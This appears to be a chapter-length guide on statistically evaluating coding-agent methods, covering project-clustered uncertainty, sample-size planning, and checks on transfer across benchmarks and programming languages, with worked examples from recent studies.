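*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports this check for four variations on a baseline coding agent, tested on tasks from 15 projects. One variation's solve rate was about 2 points below the baseline's, and the gap stayed between 1.4 and 3.0 points whichever project was left out. For each of the other three, leaving out a single project could change an estimated gain into a loss or the reverse. When the analysis treated projects as the units, all four 95% intervals included zero.

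If the gain stays similar whichever project is left out, it probably doesn't depend on one outlier, but the sample may still be unrepresentative. If all twelve projects are popular libraries, for example, this check can't show whether the method works on other kinds of project.

### Resampling whole projects

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data already collected. Drawing individual tasks would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent, so the team draws whole projects:

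1. Pick 12 projects at random from the 12, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the tasks of each project picked, counting them twice if the project appears twice, and calculate the gain.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the gains.

On Verified, about 35% of the samples would contain no Django tasks, with gains centred on roughly 2 points. Another 38% would contain Django once, with gains around 6 points, and the rest would contain it at least twice, with gains of nearly 8 points or more. The interval therefore depends mainly on how often Django is drawn.

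Clustered standard errors are quicker to calculate. For each project, the team adds up the differences between its task scores and the average gain, then squares the total. Django solved 24 extra tasks where the average gain would give 13.9, so its total is 10.1. Adding the squares for all twelve projects, taking the square root and dividing by 500 gives a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 1.5 for independent tasks. Django accounts for 86% of the sum of squares. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error in a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

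Both calculations understate the uncertainty when there are few projects, because they only use the variation among those projects. Qiu tested this by repeatedly drawing 40 tasks from Verified and checking how often a 95% interval contained the score on all 500. When the tasks came from eight projects, intervals from resampling whole projects contained it 91% of the time. With four projects that fell to 82%, with two to 53%, and with one to zero.

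Qiu got better results by widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, using an intraclass correlation from other systems' results on the same benchmark. Those intervals contained the score 94% to 95% of the time, and three earlier submissions were enough for a useful estimate. For a gain, the team would need the intraclass correlation of paired scores, perhaps from earlier versions of its own method. With the earlier value of 0.014, the interval for the 6-point gain would run from about 1 to 11 points.

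Resampling whole projects doesn't always change the conclusion. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that luck had inflated the top score on a SWE-bench Verified leaderboard by 0.9 points, and this estimate was broadly stable under resampling schemes that accounted for related tasks.

### What a strong result looks like by project

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a package of scaffold changes that shortens old tool output as the model's context window fills up and steps in when the agent repeats itself. With a deliberately small window, the package raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169 from Verified, a gain of 17.2 percentage points. With the package, the agent solved 34 tasks that the baseline had failed and failed 5 that the baseline had solved. A test that treats tasks as independent gives a p-value below 0.0001, so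 a split this uneven would be very rare if the package had no effect.

Lewis then used a sign test, which counts only whether each project had a gain or a loss, not how large it was. The 169 tasks came from 11 projects, of which six had a gain, none had a loss and five didn't change. After a correction for running six such tests, the p-value was 0.0625, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

On SWE-bench Pro, the gain was smaller, at 13.0 points, but all 11 projects improved and the corrected p-value was 0.006. This is better evidence that the package helps across projects. But Lewis developed the package partly through runs on the same families of benchmarks, so these weren't clean test projects.

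The sign test is crude, but one large project can't easily skew it. Even if all five projects in a test improve, the two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so getting below 0.05 takes at least six projects, however many tasks each one has.

Resampling gave Lewis a less cautious result. The 95% interval for the gain on Verified ran from 10.7 to 23.7 points when individual tasks were resampled, and from 9.6 to 20.1 when whole projects were. Resampling whole projects should usually give a wider interval, but here it gave a narrower one, which is a reason not to rely on resampling alone with only 11 projects.

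### Fitting a model with project effects

A mixed model estimates the average gain and its variation between projects together. In its simplest form:

score of a task = average gain + project's deviation + task's deviation

The model assumes that the project deviations follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and estimates its standard deviation, the between-project spread. If that spread is about 4 points, the estimate for pylint gives a weight of 12% to pylint's own result of −10 points and 88% to the average across projects, because pylint has only ten tasks. Django has 231 tasks, so its own result gets a weight of 76%.

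A mixed model avoids giving too much weight to results from small projects, but it needs enough projects to estimate how much the gain varies between them. In simulations with only six scaffolds, Bulut's mixed model produced 95% intervals that contained the true value 82% to 92% of the time. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* uses clustered standard errors instead, because mixed models converged unreliably on its skewed data.

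A simple mixed model also assumes that tasks are equally similar within every project. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that clustered standard errors don't need this assumption because they measure the similarity directly, and suggests comparing the two methods on held-out data. If they give very different answers, the team should find out which projects are responsible before choosing one.

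### The average gain and the next project's gain

Suppose the team now runs the frozen step on 12 test projects with 100 tasks each. The mean gain per project is 4 points. The 12 gains have a standard deviation of about 5.3 points, but some of that is noise. With 100 tasks, chance alone would make a project's gain vary by about 3.4 points, so the spread in the true gains is roughly:

√(5.3² − 3.4²) ≈ 4 points

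The standard error of the mean is 5.3 / √12, or about 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average gain is:

4 ± 2.20 × 1.5, or 0.7 to 7.3 points

The multiplier is 2.20 instead of the usual 1.96 because the team estimated the variation from only 12 projects. The interval excludes zero, so the team has reasonable evidence that the step helps on average across projects like these.

A company that wants to use the step on its own codebase needs a prediction interval, the range in which the true gain on one new project should fall. That calculation includes the spread between projects as well as the uncertainty about the mean:

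4 ± 2.23 × √(4² + 1.5²), or −5.5 to 13.5 points

The multiplier is slightly larger because the spread is itself an estimate. Both intervals are correct, but readers who see only the one from 0.7 to 7.3 may think their own project will gain at least a little. If the true gains follow a bell curve with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 4, the step makes the model worse on about one project in six.

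Bulut's predictions for untested combinations of model and scaffold work the same way. A new pair may behave unusually even if its model and scaffold have each been tested in other combinations, so the standard error includes the variation between pairs.

Adding projects eventually narrows the confidence interval to almost nothing, but the prediction interval stays wide. With thousands of test projects, it would still run from about −4 to 12 points, because the gain itself varies that much between projects. The only way to narrow it further is to learn which kinds of project gain more. Both the average and the prediction interval apply only to projects similar to those in the sample.

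### More projects or more tasks per project

The variance of the average gain has one part that shrinks with the number of projects and another that shrinks with the total number of tasks:

variance = spread² / projects + task variation² / (projects × tasks per project)

With a spread of 4 points and task variation of 34 points, different designs give these standard errors:

| Projects | Tasks per project | Total tasks | Standard error (points) |
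|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25 | 300 | 2.28 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 1.52 |
| 12 | 400 | 4,800 | 1.26 |
| 48 | 25 | 1,200 | 1.14 |
| 120 | 10 | 1,200 | 1.05 |

Quadrupling the number of tasks in the same 12 projects reduces the standard error from 1.52 to 1.26. Spreading the original 1,200 tasks over 48 projects instead reduces it to 1.14. Even unlimited tasks from 12 projects would leave a standard error of 1.15.

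Qiu found the same pattern in GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants generated from each template. A score based on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. The increase was larger than it would be for code, because variants of the same template have an intraclass correlation of 0.74 and are much more alike than tasks from the same software project.

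The formula also gives the number of projects the team needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 4 points at the usual 5% significance level, it would need roughly:

| Tasks per project | Projects | Total tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 650 |
| 25 | 31 | 775 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 14 | 1,400 |

These figures are slightly too low for small samples, and adding two projects to each row corrects most of the error. To detect a gain of 2 points, the team would need about four times as many projects. The number needed also depends on the assumed spread, so the team should estimate the spread from its validation projects if it can.

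Few benchmarks have this many projects. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) lists 10 projects for NoCode-bench, 34 for Rust-SWE-bench and 39 for Multi-SWE-bench, which divides them among several programming languages. Combining benchmarks adds projects but also mixes different kinds of task.

Benchmarks with similar numbers of tasks can have very different effective numbers of projects. SWA-Bench, from *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025), has 535 tasks, close to the 500 in Verified, but they come from 44 Python projects, none of which supplies more than 42. Its effective number of projects is about 23, compared with 3.9 for Verified. At an intraclass correlation of 0.05, its tasks give about as much information as 250 independent ones, compared with 67 for Verified.

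A team can also draw its own sample from SWE-rebench V2, whose tasks Badertdinov and colleagues publish with pre-built environments.

With only 10 tasks from each project, the standard error of a single project's gain is about 11 points, so the team can measure the average gain but can't tell which projects benefited. For the call-graph step, a sensible compromise is to take 10 to 25 tasks from most projects and 100 or more from a few where the written claim predicts trouble, such as a plugin system that chooses its functions at runtime. The team should weight projects equally or report the difficult ones separately, so that the larger samples don't dominate the overall average.

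## Repeating the test on other benchmarks

When a team samples its own test projects, it also writes the rules that turn the projects' histories into tasks, and those rules affect the result. A benchmark built by another team has different projects, words its requests differently and often uses a different kind of task. Repeating the comparison on it therefore tests parts of the claim that a new sample of projects would not.

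Automated program repair is an example of a field that was slow to repeat its tests on other benchmarks. Repair tools of the 2010s took a Java program with a failing test and searched for an edit that made the tests pass. Most of their makers reported results on a single collection of bugs, typically Defects4J, which covers six projects. Durieux, Madeiral and colleagues ran 11 of these tools on all 2,141 bugs in five collections (*Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools*, 2019). Between them, the tools produced a patch that passed the tests for 47% of the bugs in Defects4J and for 10% to 30% in each of the other four.

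This comparison is between scores, though, and the bugs in Defects4J may simply be easier to patch. A repair tool has no natural baseline run without the tool, which could help show whether the bugs are easier or the tool is fitted to familiar ones. A method for a code model can be compared with the same model without the method, so the call-graph team can measure a gain on every benchmark.

### The procedure

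1. Freeze the method, and allow only changes that the base shares. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, a study of automatically tuned scaffolds, moved agents to a benchmark with a different message format. They wrote one adapter for tuned and untuned agents alike and left the tuned instructions as they were.
2. Choose benchmarks that change the projects first and the kind of task second.
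3. On each benchmark, run the base and the method in the same scaffold, with the same limits and the same number of attempts. The scaffold can differ from one benchmark to the next.
4. Compare the gains, not the scores.
5. Count overlapping benchmarks once. A new version of a benchmark often keeps most of its old tasks.
6. Pool the gains with a test that compares the two versions only within each benchmark.
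7. Report every benchmark run. If a team tries a useless method on twelve benchmarks, about six will show a gain by luck, and a paper with only those six would look like strong evidence.

The order in step 2 matters because a benchmark that changes everything gives a result nobody can interpret. For the call-graph step, the choices might look like this:

| | Projects the team developed on | New projects |
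|---|---|---|
| **Resolving issues** | Newer issues from the twelve SWE-bench projects | SWE-bench Pro |
| **Other work** | SWT-Bench, where the model writes tests for SWE-bench issues | DeepSWE, where it builds new features in 91 repositories |

If the step gains 6 points on Verified and nothing on DeepSWE, the cause could be the new projects or the size of DeepSWE's tasks, whose reference solutions add 668 lines on average. A result from SWE-bench Pro would help separate these explanations, although its edits are also larger than Verified's. The step handles only Python, so the team should run only the Python tasks in these benchmarks and report how many there are.

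### Pooling the results

Few benchmarks are large enough to settle a small gain alone. Suppose the team runs the frozen step on three of them:

| Benchmark | Solved only with the step | Solved only without it | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 16 | +12 |
| B | 9 | 6 | +3 |
| C | 7 | 4 | +3 |
| Total | 44 | 26 | +18 |

If the step had no effect, the net total over the 70 tasks whose result changed would have a standard deviation of √70, or about 8.4. The actual total is 2.15 standard deviations above zero, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.03. Benchmark A alone gives 0.07, and the other two benchmarks give much higher p-values.

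This is a stratified test, since the team compares results within each benchmark before combining them. Pooling all the tasks first can be badly misleading. Suppose the model solves 60% of an easy benchmark and 10% of a hard one, with or without the step. The team runs the model without the step on 100 tasks from each benchmark, and with the step on 200 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. The model solves 35% of the pooled tasks without the step and 43% with it, so the step appears to add 8 points even though it has no effect.

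The largest benchmark dominates the total, so the team should also report the gain on each benchmark separately. The calculation treats tasks as independent, so it must allow for tasks that share a project, just as a test on one benchmark must.

### Seven checkpoints that mostly didn't transfer

Two studies from 2026 tried something like this procedure on training recipes and got nearly opposite results.

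Shibaev and colleagues, most of them at the software company JetBrains, kept the project the same and changed the task. They took one snapshot of Django and made three kinds of task from its methods:

- In generation, the model gets a method's signature and description and writes the body.
- In completion, it gets the first half of a method and writes the rest.
- In repair, it gets a file with one broken method, plus the error output from Django's tests, and has to find and fix the method.

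To choose the tests for each method, the researchers replaced its body with `return None` and noted which tests failed. The final test set had 359 methods. As a more distant test, the researchers added 341 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming puzzles.

They then compared seven public checkpoints with their base models. Other groups had trained these checkpoints to resolve issues as agents and had reported large gains on Verified. If the training had taught general coding skill, the checkpoints should also do better than their base models on other work in Django. The table gives the change from the base model in percentage points.

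| Checkpoint | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE (32B) | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
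| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview (32B) | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Outside SWE-bench, scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons, and no checkpoint improved on all four tests. Six of the seven checkpoints got slightly better at generation, but six got worse at both completion and repair. Each model answered each question only once, so a change of two or three points (about ten methods) is weak evidence in either direction.

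The researchers also trained two of the base models on each Django task in turn. All six resulting models improved on their training task, by 5.3 to 23.1 points, but got worse in 13 of 18 comparisons on the other tasks.

Part of the decline comes from how the models format their answers. SWE-agent-LM-7B often wrapped its code in the tags an agent uses to call a tool, which the grading program couldn't read. That checkpoint accounts for about 60% of the net decline on the Django tasks. Across all seven checkpoints, 47% of the answers that went from right to wrong had formatting or indentation errors, and the rest had more substantial mistakes.

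In the paper's main experiments, the model saw a prompt and gave one reply, with no scaffold. An appendix reports that, for the generation task, the researchers also ran two of the checkpoints and their base models as agents, with ten steps to finish each method.

| Model | Base, no scaffold | Trained, no scaffold | Base, in scaffold | Trained, in scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 52.9% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 24.5% |
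| 32B | 64.1% | 66.6% | 8.6% | 39.6% |

On the same Django methods, training lowers the small model's score by 47 points without a scaffold and raises it by 25 points with one. It raises the large model's score by 2.5 points without a scaffold and 31 points with one. The scaffold can therefore decide whether a training recipe looks harmful or excellent, so it has to be the same for the trained and untrained versions and match the claim being tested. Given 75 steps, the trained 32B model reached 63.5%, roughly what its base model scores with a plain prompt. Someone who only needs methods written from descriptions would gain little from either the training or the scaffold.

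### One model that improved on six benchmarks

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) report gains on every benchmark they tried. They work at Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers.

The starting model was Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, which was then trained with reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each task, and training makes it more likely to act as it did in the better ones. Experts wrote the 1,700 tasks, of which 1,000 require a change to a real repository and 700 require a result in a command-line environment. The reward for an attempt is the share of checks on the requested work that it passes, but a repository attempt gets no reward if it breaks any test of existing behaviour.

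The researchers chose in advance which checkpoint to report, did not tune settings on any benchmark, and state that they ran only these six.

| Benchmark | What differs from training | Scaffold | Tasks | Before | After | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Little | mini-SWE-agent | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | +4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) |
| DeepSWE | Larger features | mini-SWE-agent | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | +12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) |
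| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Scaffold | Terminus 2 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | +14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks, open internet | mini-SWE-agent | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | +10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Same as Terminal-Bench 3 | mini-SWE-agent | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | +7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
| SWE-Marathon | Builds that take hours; scaffold | Claude Code | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | +20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) |

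Three of the six intervals include zero, so the evidence that the method generalises depends on the pooled result. Terminal-Bench 4 is Terminal-Bench 3 with 8 tasks removed and 19 repaired, so the researchers counted only version 4, which had the smaller gain. Across the remaining five benchmarks, the trained model solved 71 more of the 1,019 tasks, a gain of 7.0 percentage points with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0.

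The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test is a stratified test: it compares two unpaired runs within each benchmark, then combines the results. Both versions of the model attempted the same number of tasks, so if training had no effect, the trained model would have about half of the successes on each benchmark. Across the five benchmarks, it had 35.5 more successes than that. The standard deviation of this total under chance alone is about 10.5, so the result is 3.4 standard deviations from zero (p ≈ 0.0007). The pooled gain is weighted towards SWE-bench Pro, which supplies 72% of the tasks. The unweighted average of the five gains is 11.9 points.

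Two of the base model's scores came from public leaderboards. On DeepSWE, the base model solved 35 tasks in the leaderboard's run and 30 in the researchers' own run with the same scaffold. They reported the gain over the higher score, which is the cautious choice. They did not run the base model themselves on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so the size of that gain is less certain. When they left out both benchmarks, the pooled p-value rose to 0.02.

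Mehta and colleagues also read pairs of transcripts to see what had changed. In one task, which asked for a web feature with 20 requirements, the base model built nearly all of it but defined two functions in the wrong place and passed 121 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all of them. Near misses like this were common. The base model's median failed run on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. They conclude that the model learned to finish its work and did not learn new facts about any domain. That seems plausible, but they mainly read tasks that the trained model had newly solved, where such evidence would appear.

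### Why the two results differ

The two studies differ in so many ways that no single cause can be isolated, but some are more likely than others.

The scaffold is probably the biggest difference between the two studies. All six benchmarks in the Surge study ask an agent to work in an environment until it is done, which is also how the model was trained. The JetBrains tests mostly ask for one reply. When Shibaev and colleagues ran their models as agents, the trained checkpoints beat their base models by a wide margin. These results fit the explanation that training a model as an agent helps with other agent work but does little for writing a method in a single reply. Neither study shows that training improves coding in general.

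Model size also matters. SWE-agent-LM-7B lost the ability to follow the answer format, but the 32B version, which had the same kind of training, kept it. Kimi K2.7 Code has about thirty times as many parameters as the largest JetBrains checkpoints, though it uses only 32 billion of them at a time.

There is little evidence on the effect of the training method. Shibaev and colleagues describe their checkpoints as models fine-tuned on recorded attempts at resolving issues. But according to Mehta and colleagues, one of them, DeepSWE-Preview (unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark), was trained with reinforcement learning alone. It is the only one of the seven that improved on three of the four outside tests, but it started from a different base model, and most of its gains were under a point.

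The Surge study has no control group in which the same model was trained for as long on ordinary repository tasks. Its results therefore support the claim that this training transfers, but not the claim that expert-written tasks are the reason. Surge sells such tasks, so the second claim needs outside replication. The researchers checked that no training task came from a benchmark task, but the two sets could still share repositories. The JetBrains paper has its own slant, since it is a position paper against relying on a few benchmarks, and its checkpoints are small and old by late-2026 standards. Both studies used single runs of the models they trained or tested.

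*HYBRID-GYM* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about training data, because it compares several training sets on the same base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Two of these sets, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith, were also used to train checkpoints in the JetBrains study. All three of the paper's tests are agent tasks: resolving issues, writing tests for issues, and building a library.

| Training set | Resolving issues | Writing tests | Building a library |
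|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym (issues) | +13.6 | −6.2 | +1.2 |
| R2E-Gym (issues) | +27.4 | −4.6 | +3.2 |
| SWE-smith (issues) | +33.2 | +1.6 | +4.0 |
| Hybrid-Gym (synthetic) | +25.4 | +7.9 | +5.1 |

Hybrid-Gym's tasks include finding a function from a description and listing every function that a given one calls, but none involve resolving issues or writing tests. Models trained on it still improved on all three benchmarks. Two of the three training sets made up only of issue-resolving tasks made the model worse at writing tests, so narrow training can fail to transfer even when the model works as an agent throughout.

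The researchers also tried training on tasks from SWE-bench's own twelve projects. On a subset of 50 easy SWE-bench tasks, this worked no better than training on other projects, and training on one task from each of 500 repositories worked best. This result is mildly reassuring about methods that learn skills, but it is weaker evidence about hand-written rules like those in the call-graph step.

A model can also carry a skill from one scaffold to another. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 72B model inside a fixed workflow that finds the file, edits it and writes a test. They left SWE-bench Verified's projects out of the main training data. With one patch and one test per task, the model resolved 48.0% of Verified in that workflow. After further training on 5,000 agent transcripts, it scored about the same, 48.6%, as an agent without the fixed workflow. The workflow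 reached 60.4% when the model wrote 40 patches and 40 tests per task and the best patch was picked.

### Moving a tuned scaffold

A tuned scaffold is closer to the call-graph step than a trained model is, since neither the scaffold nor the step changes the model. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent rewrite a scaffold over ten rounds, starting from one with only a command line. GPT-5.4's score on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, but the agent had tuned the scaffold on those same tasks.

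They then froze the scaffold and ran it on SWE-bench Verified. The score rose from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks out of 500. Django gained four tasks and sphinx one, while scikit-learn lost two and xarray and astropy lost one each. Two rival tuning methods, which only add text to the prompt, scored slightly below the starting scaffold. The tuned scaffold did no overall harm on the new benchmark and used 12% fewer tokens, but its gain shrank from 7.3 points to 0.4. These results support a more modest claim than the paper's conclusion that the tuned scaffold captures general engineering experience.

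The scaffold also raised the scores of five other model configurations by 2.3 to 10.1 points. Those runs used the same 89 tasks, so they test whether the gain carries over to other models, but not whether it carries over to other projects.

Extra attempts may also explain part of the original gain. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the same tuning procedure for half as many rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three models. The untuned scaffold averaged 68.2% and the tuned one 67.4%. A simple alternative with the same budget, making five attempts with the untuned scaffold and letting the model choose one, scored 72.3%. None of these methods had access to the tests. Because the run was shorter, this isn't a direct replication, but a team that moves its method to a new benchmark should include the simple alternative there too.

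*Beneath the Surface*, the largest study of moving scaffolds between benchmarks, applied four tuning methods to two scaffolds on each of two benchmarks. This produced 16 tuned agents, all using GPT-5.4. Eight were tuned on Terminal-Bench 2 and then tested on DeepSWE. The other eight were tuned on τ³-Banking, which has customer-service tasks at a bank, and then tested on τ²-bench, which covers shops, airlines and telecoms. Each agent tried every task eight times, so the study could measure both the average success rate and the coverage, the share of tasks an agent solved at least once.

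| Move | Agents whose coverage rose | Agents whose average success rose |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 to DeepSWE | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| τ³-Banking to τ²-bench | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Whether tuning transferred depends on the target and the measure. On τ²-bench, coverage (the share of tasks solved at least once) fell by a point or less, from over 96% for the untuned agents. On DeepSWE, one tuned version of Codex had coverage of 85.0%, up from 77.0%, but its average success rate was almost unchanged, at 45.0% compared with 45.1%. A resolved rate from one run per task estimates that average, so a team reporting it would have found no gain. A team that can run eight tries per task and has a good way to pick the best one might have found a useful gain.

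A test can also hold out scaffolds, just as it can hold out projects. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that were trained in many scaffolds and then tested in others not used in training, including OpenClaw. On OpenClaw, they outperformed models trained in a single scaffold, at both model sizes and on all three benchmarks. The call-graph team could do a small version of this by running its step once in a scaffold other than mini-SWE-agent.

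### What each pattern of results supports

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Gain on the development benchmark, about zero on the others | The method helps on the tasks or projects it was tuned on |
| Gain on new projects with the same kind of task, none on other kinds | The method helps with that kind of task, in projects like those tested |
| Gain on several agent benchmarks, loss when the model gives one reply | The method makes the model a better agent; keep the old version for other uses |
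| Lower scores on a harder benchmark, similar gain | The gain carries over, and the new tasks are harder |
| Small gains everywhere, with only the pooled interval excluding zero | The method helps on average over these benchmarks, but perhaps not on each one |
| Gains on some benchmarks and clear losses on others | No general claim; state the gain for each target |
| More tasks solved in eight tries, same average success | The method helps users who can make several attempts and recognise a good one |
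| Gain only against somebody else's published baseline | A provisional gain, until the same team runs both versions |
| A good score on a second benchmark, with no base run | Nothing about the gain |

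## Testing across programming languages

The call-graph step reads Python source code, so the team has to rewrite part of the tool before running it on a Java project. If the gain then disappears, the idea may not suit Java, the rewrite may be poor, or the Java projects may be harder. Telling these explanations apart takes more planning than adding another Python benchmark.

### What changes with the language

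Here is the same function in Python and in Java:

```python
def checkout(basket, gateway):
    return gateway.charge(basket.total())
```

```java
Receipt checkout(Basket basket, Gateway gateway) {
    return gateway.charge(basket.total());
}
```

To add the Python version to a call graph, a tool has to work out which `charge` method the line will run. Any class in the project with a method of that name is a candidate. The Java version declares the type of `gateway`, so the only candidates are `Gateway` and the classes that extend or implement it. If there are six of those, the Java call is still ambiguous, but far less so than the Python one.

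Types also change the feedback an agent receives. If it misspells `total` as `totl`, Python accepts the file and fails only when a test reaches that line, whereas the Java compiler rejects the file and points to the mistake. If the agent changes what `charge` accepts, the compiler lists every call that no longer matches, which is some of the information the call graph was meant to provide. Static types should therefore make the graph more accurate but also make the model less dependent on it, and only an experiment can show which effect is larger.

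| What changes | Example | How much the call-graph step depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Types | Java declares what `gateway` is | Heavily, because types decide how many calls have a known target |
| Syntax | Python's built-in `ast` parser reads only Python | Heavily, because each language needs its own parser and rules for recognising a call |
| Build and test systems | A change to C++ code has no effect until somebody recompiles it | Partly, because an analyser that uses types often needs the project's dependencies |
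| Training data | There is far more public Python than Rust | Indirectly, because it affects how many tasks the model already solves |

Build and test systems cause problems unrelated to the method. Badertdinov and colleagues had many of these problems while building SWE-rebench V2, which covers 20 languages. Java alone needed separate base environments for versions 11, 17 and 21. For C and C++, the test script has to rebuild the project after applying a patch, or the tests run the old program and a correct fix appears to fail. C++ projects also report results in different formats depending on their test framework, so one log parser isn't enough. Some languages allow tests inside production files, and a rule that separates tests from fixes by file name will miss those tests.

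A mistake in any of this can look like a failure to generalise. If a broken test set-up makes a task impossible to pass, the model fails it with and without the call-graph step, so the task adds nothing to the measured gain.

### The same problems in several languages

One way to isolate the effect of the language is to give the model the same problems in each language. MultiPL-E, an early benchmark of this kind, translated short Python function-writing problems into other languages. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) avoided translation by using contest problems from LiveCodeBench whose solutions read and print text, so the same tests work for any language.

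They ran five models on 100 such problems, drawn at random, in each of Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, for 2,000 runs in total. The agent used the mini-SWE-agent scaffold and could see and run all the tests. OCaml and Rust represent languages with less training data. The Stack v2, a public collection of code, contains about 200 GB each of Python and Java, but only 12 GB of Rust and even less OCaml.

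Four of the five models solved nearly the same share of problems in every language, with each model's best and worst languages at most 7 points apart. The fifth, Gemma 4, a small open-weight model, solved 62% in OCaml and 82% to 86% in the others. Output length varied much more between languages. The table gives output tokens relative to Python on the same problems, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
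|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 (1.18–1.43) | 1.36 (1.24–1.49) | 1.30 (1.19–1.43) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.18 (1.08–1.28) | 1.16 (1.07–1.26) | 1.28 (1.18–1.39) |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.34 (1.09–1.65) | 1.57 (1.28–1.93) | 1.54 (1.25–1.88) |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 1.21 (1.03–1.42) | 1.20 (1.02–1.41) | 1.69 (1.44–1.98) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.85 (0.70–1.04) | 1.07 (0.88–1.31) | 1.44 (1.18–1.75) |

The OCaml runs used more than twice as many tokens as the Java runs, although the final solutions were about the same length. Wu and colleagues tested every intermediate version and found that 92% of Gemma's failed OCaml versions didn't compile, while the other 8% gave wrong answers. Compiler errors are useful feedback only if the model knows the language well enough to act on them. On one problem, Gemma kept the same algorithm throughout and got stuck 14 times. From turn 8 to turn 14, it switched between two versions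 it had already tried, until it identified the type error.

The intervals are narrow for a study of 100 problems because each problem serves as its own control. Differences between problems accounted for 73% to 97% of the variation in token use, depending on the model. If each language had been tested on different problems, those differences could easily have hidden a 30% effect.

Using the same problems in each language doesn't fully isolate the effect of the language. GPT-5.5 ran Python code while working on 27% of the OCaml problems, 19% of the Rust ones and 18% of the Java ones, sometimes writing the whole solution in Python before translating it. Success in OCaml can therefore partly reflect skill in Python.

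For the call-graph team, the larger problem is that the tasks are too small. The solution to a contest problem is one new file, so the call-graph step has no existing code to search, and its gain would be about zero in every language, including Python. Parallel problems suit methods that help a model write code or recover from compiler errors, but a method that searches a codebase needs to be tested on real projects.

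### Real issues from projects in each language

Tasks from real projects bring back the differences that parallel problems remove. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed group, collected 1,632 issues in seven languages from 39 projects, and 68 hired developers checked them. Its original model scores are out of date, but later researchers still use its tasks. The table shows how unevenly those tasks are spread. The last column gives the effective number of projects, which was 3.9 for SWE-bench Verified.

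| Language | Projects | Tasks | Largest project | Its share of tasks | Effective number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 3 | 428 | GitHub's command-line tool | 93% | 1.2 |
| TypeScript | 3 | 224 | Material UI | 78% | 1.5 |
| JavaScript | 6 | 356 | Svelte | 76% | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 128 | Pony compiler | 64% | 2.1 |
| Rust | 10 | 239 | clap | 55% | 3.0 |
| C++ | 5 | 129 | nlohmann/json | 43% | 3.2 |
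| Java | 9 | 128 | jackson-databind | 33% | 4.4 |

Comparing Go with Rust on this benchmark means comparing one command-line tool with a handful of Rust libraries. JavaScript and TypeScript are similar languages, but comparing them here mostly means comparing Svelte with Material UI. The average fix changes 72 lines in four files in Svelte and 331 lines in 12 files in Material UI. Even Java, which has the best spread of projects among the seven languages, takes half its tasks from three closely related projects in the Jackson family.

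Other benchmarks have different trade-offs. SWE-PolyBench covers Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. SWE-bench Multilingual spreads its tasks far more evenly over a similar number of projects, but it has only 300 tasks for nine languages, about 33 per language. SWE-rebench V2, with 3,617 projects, is large enough for a team to draw its own balanced sample.

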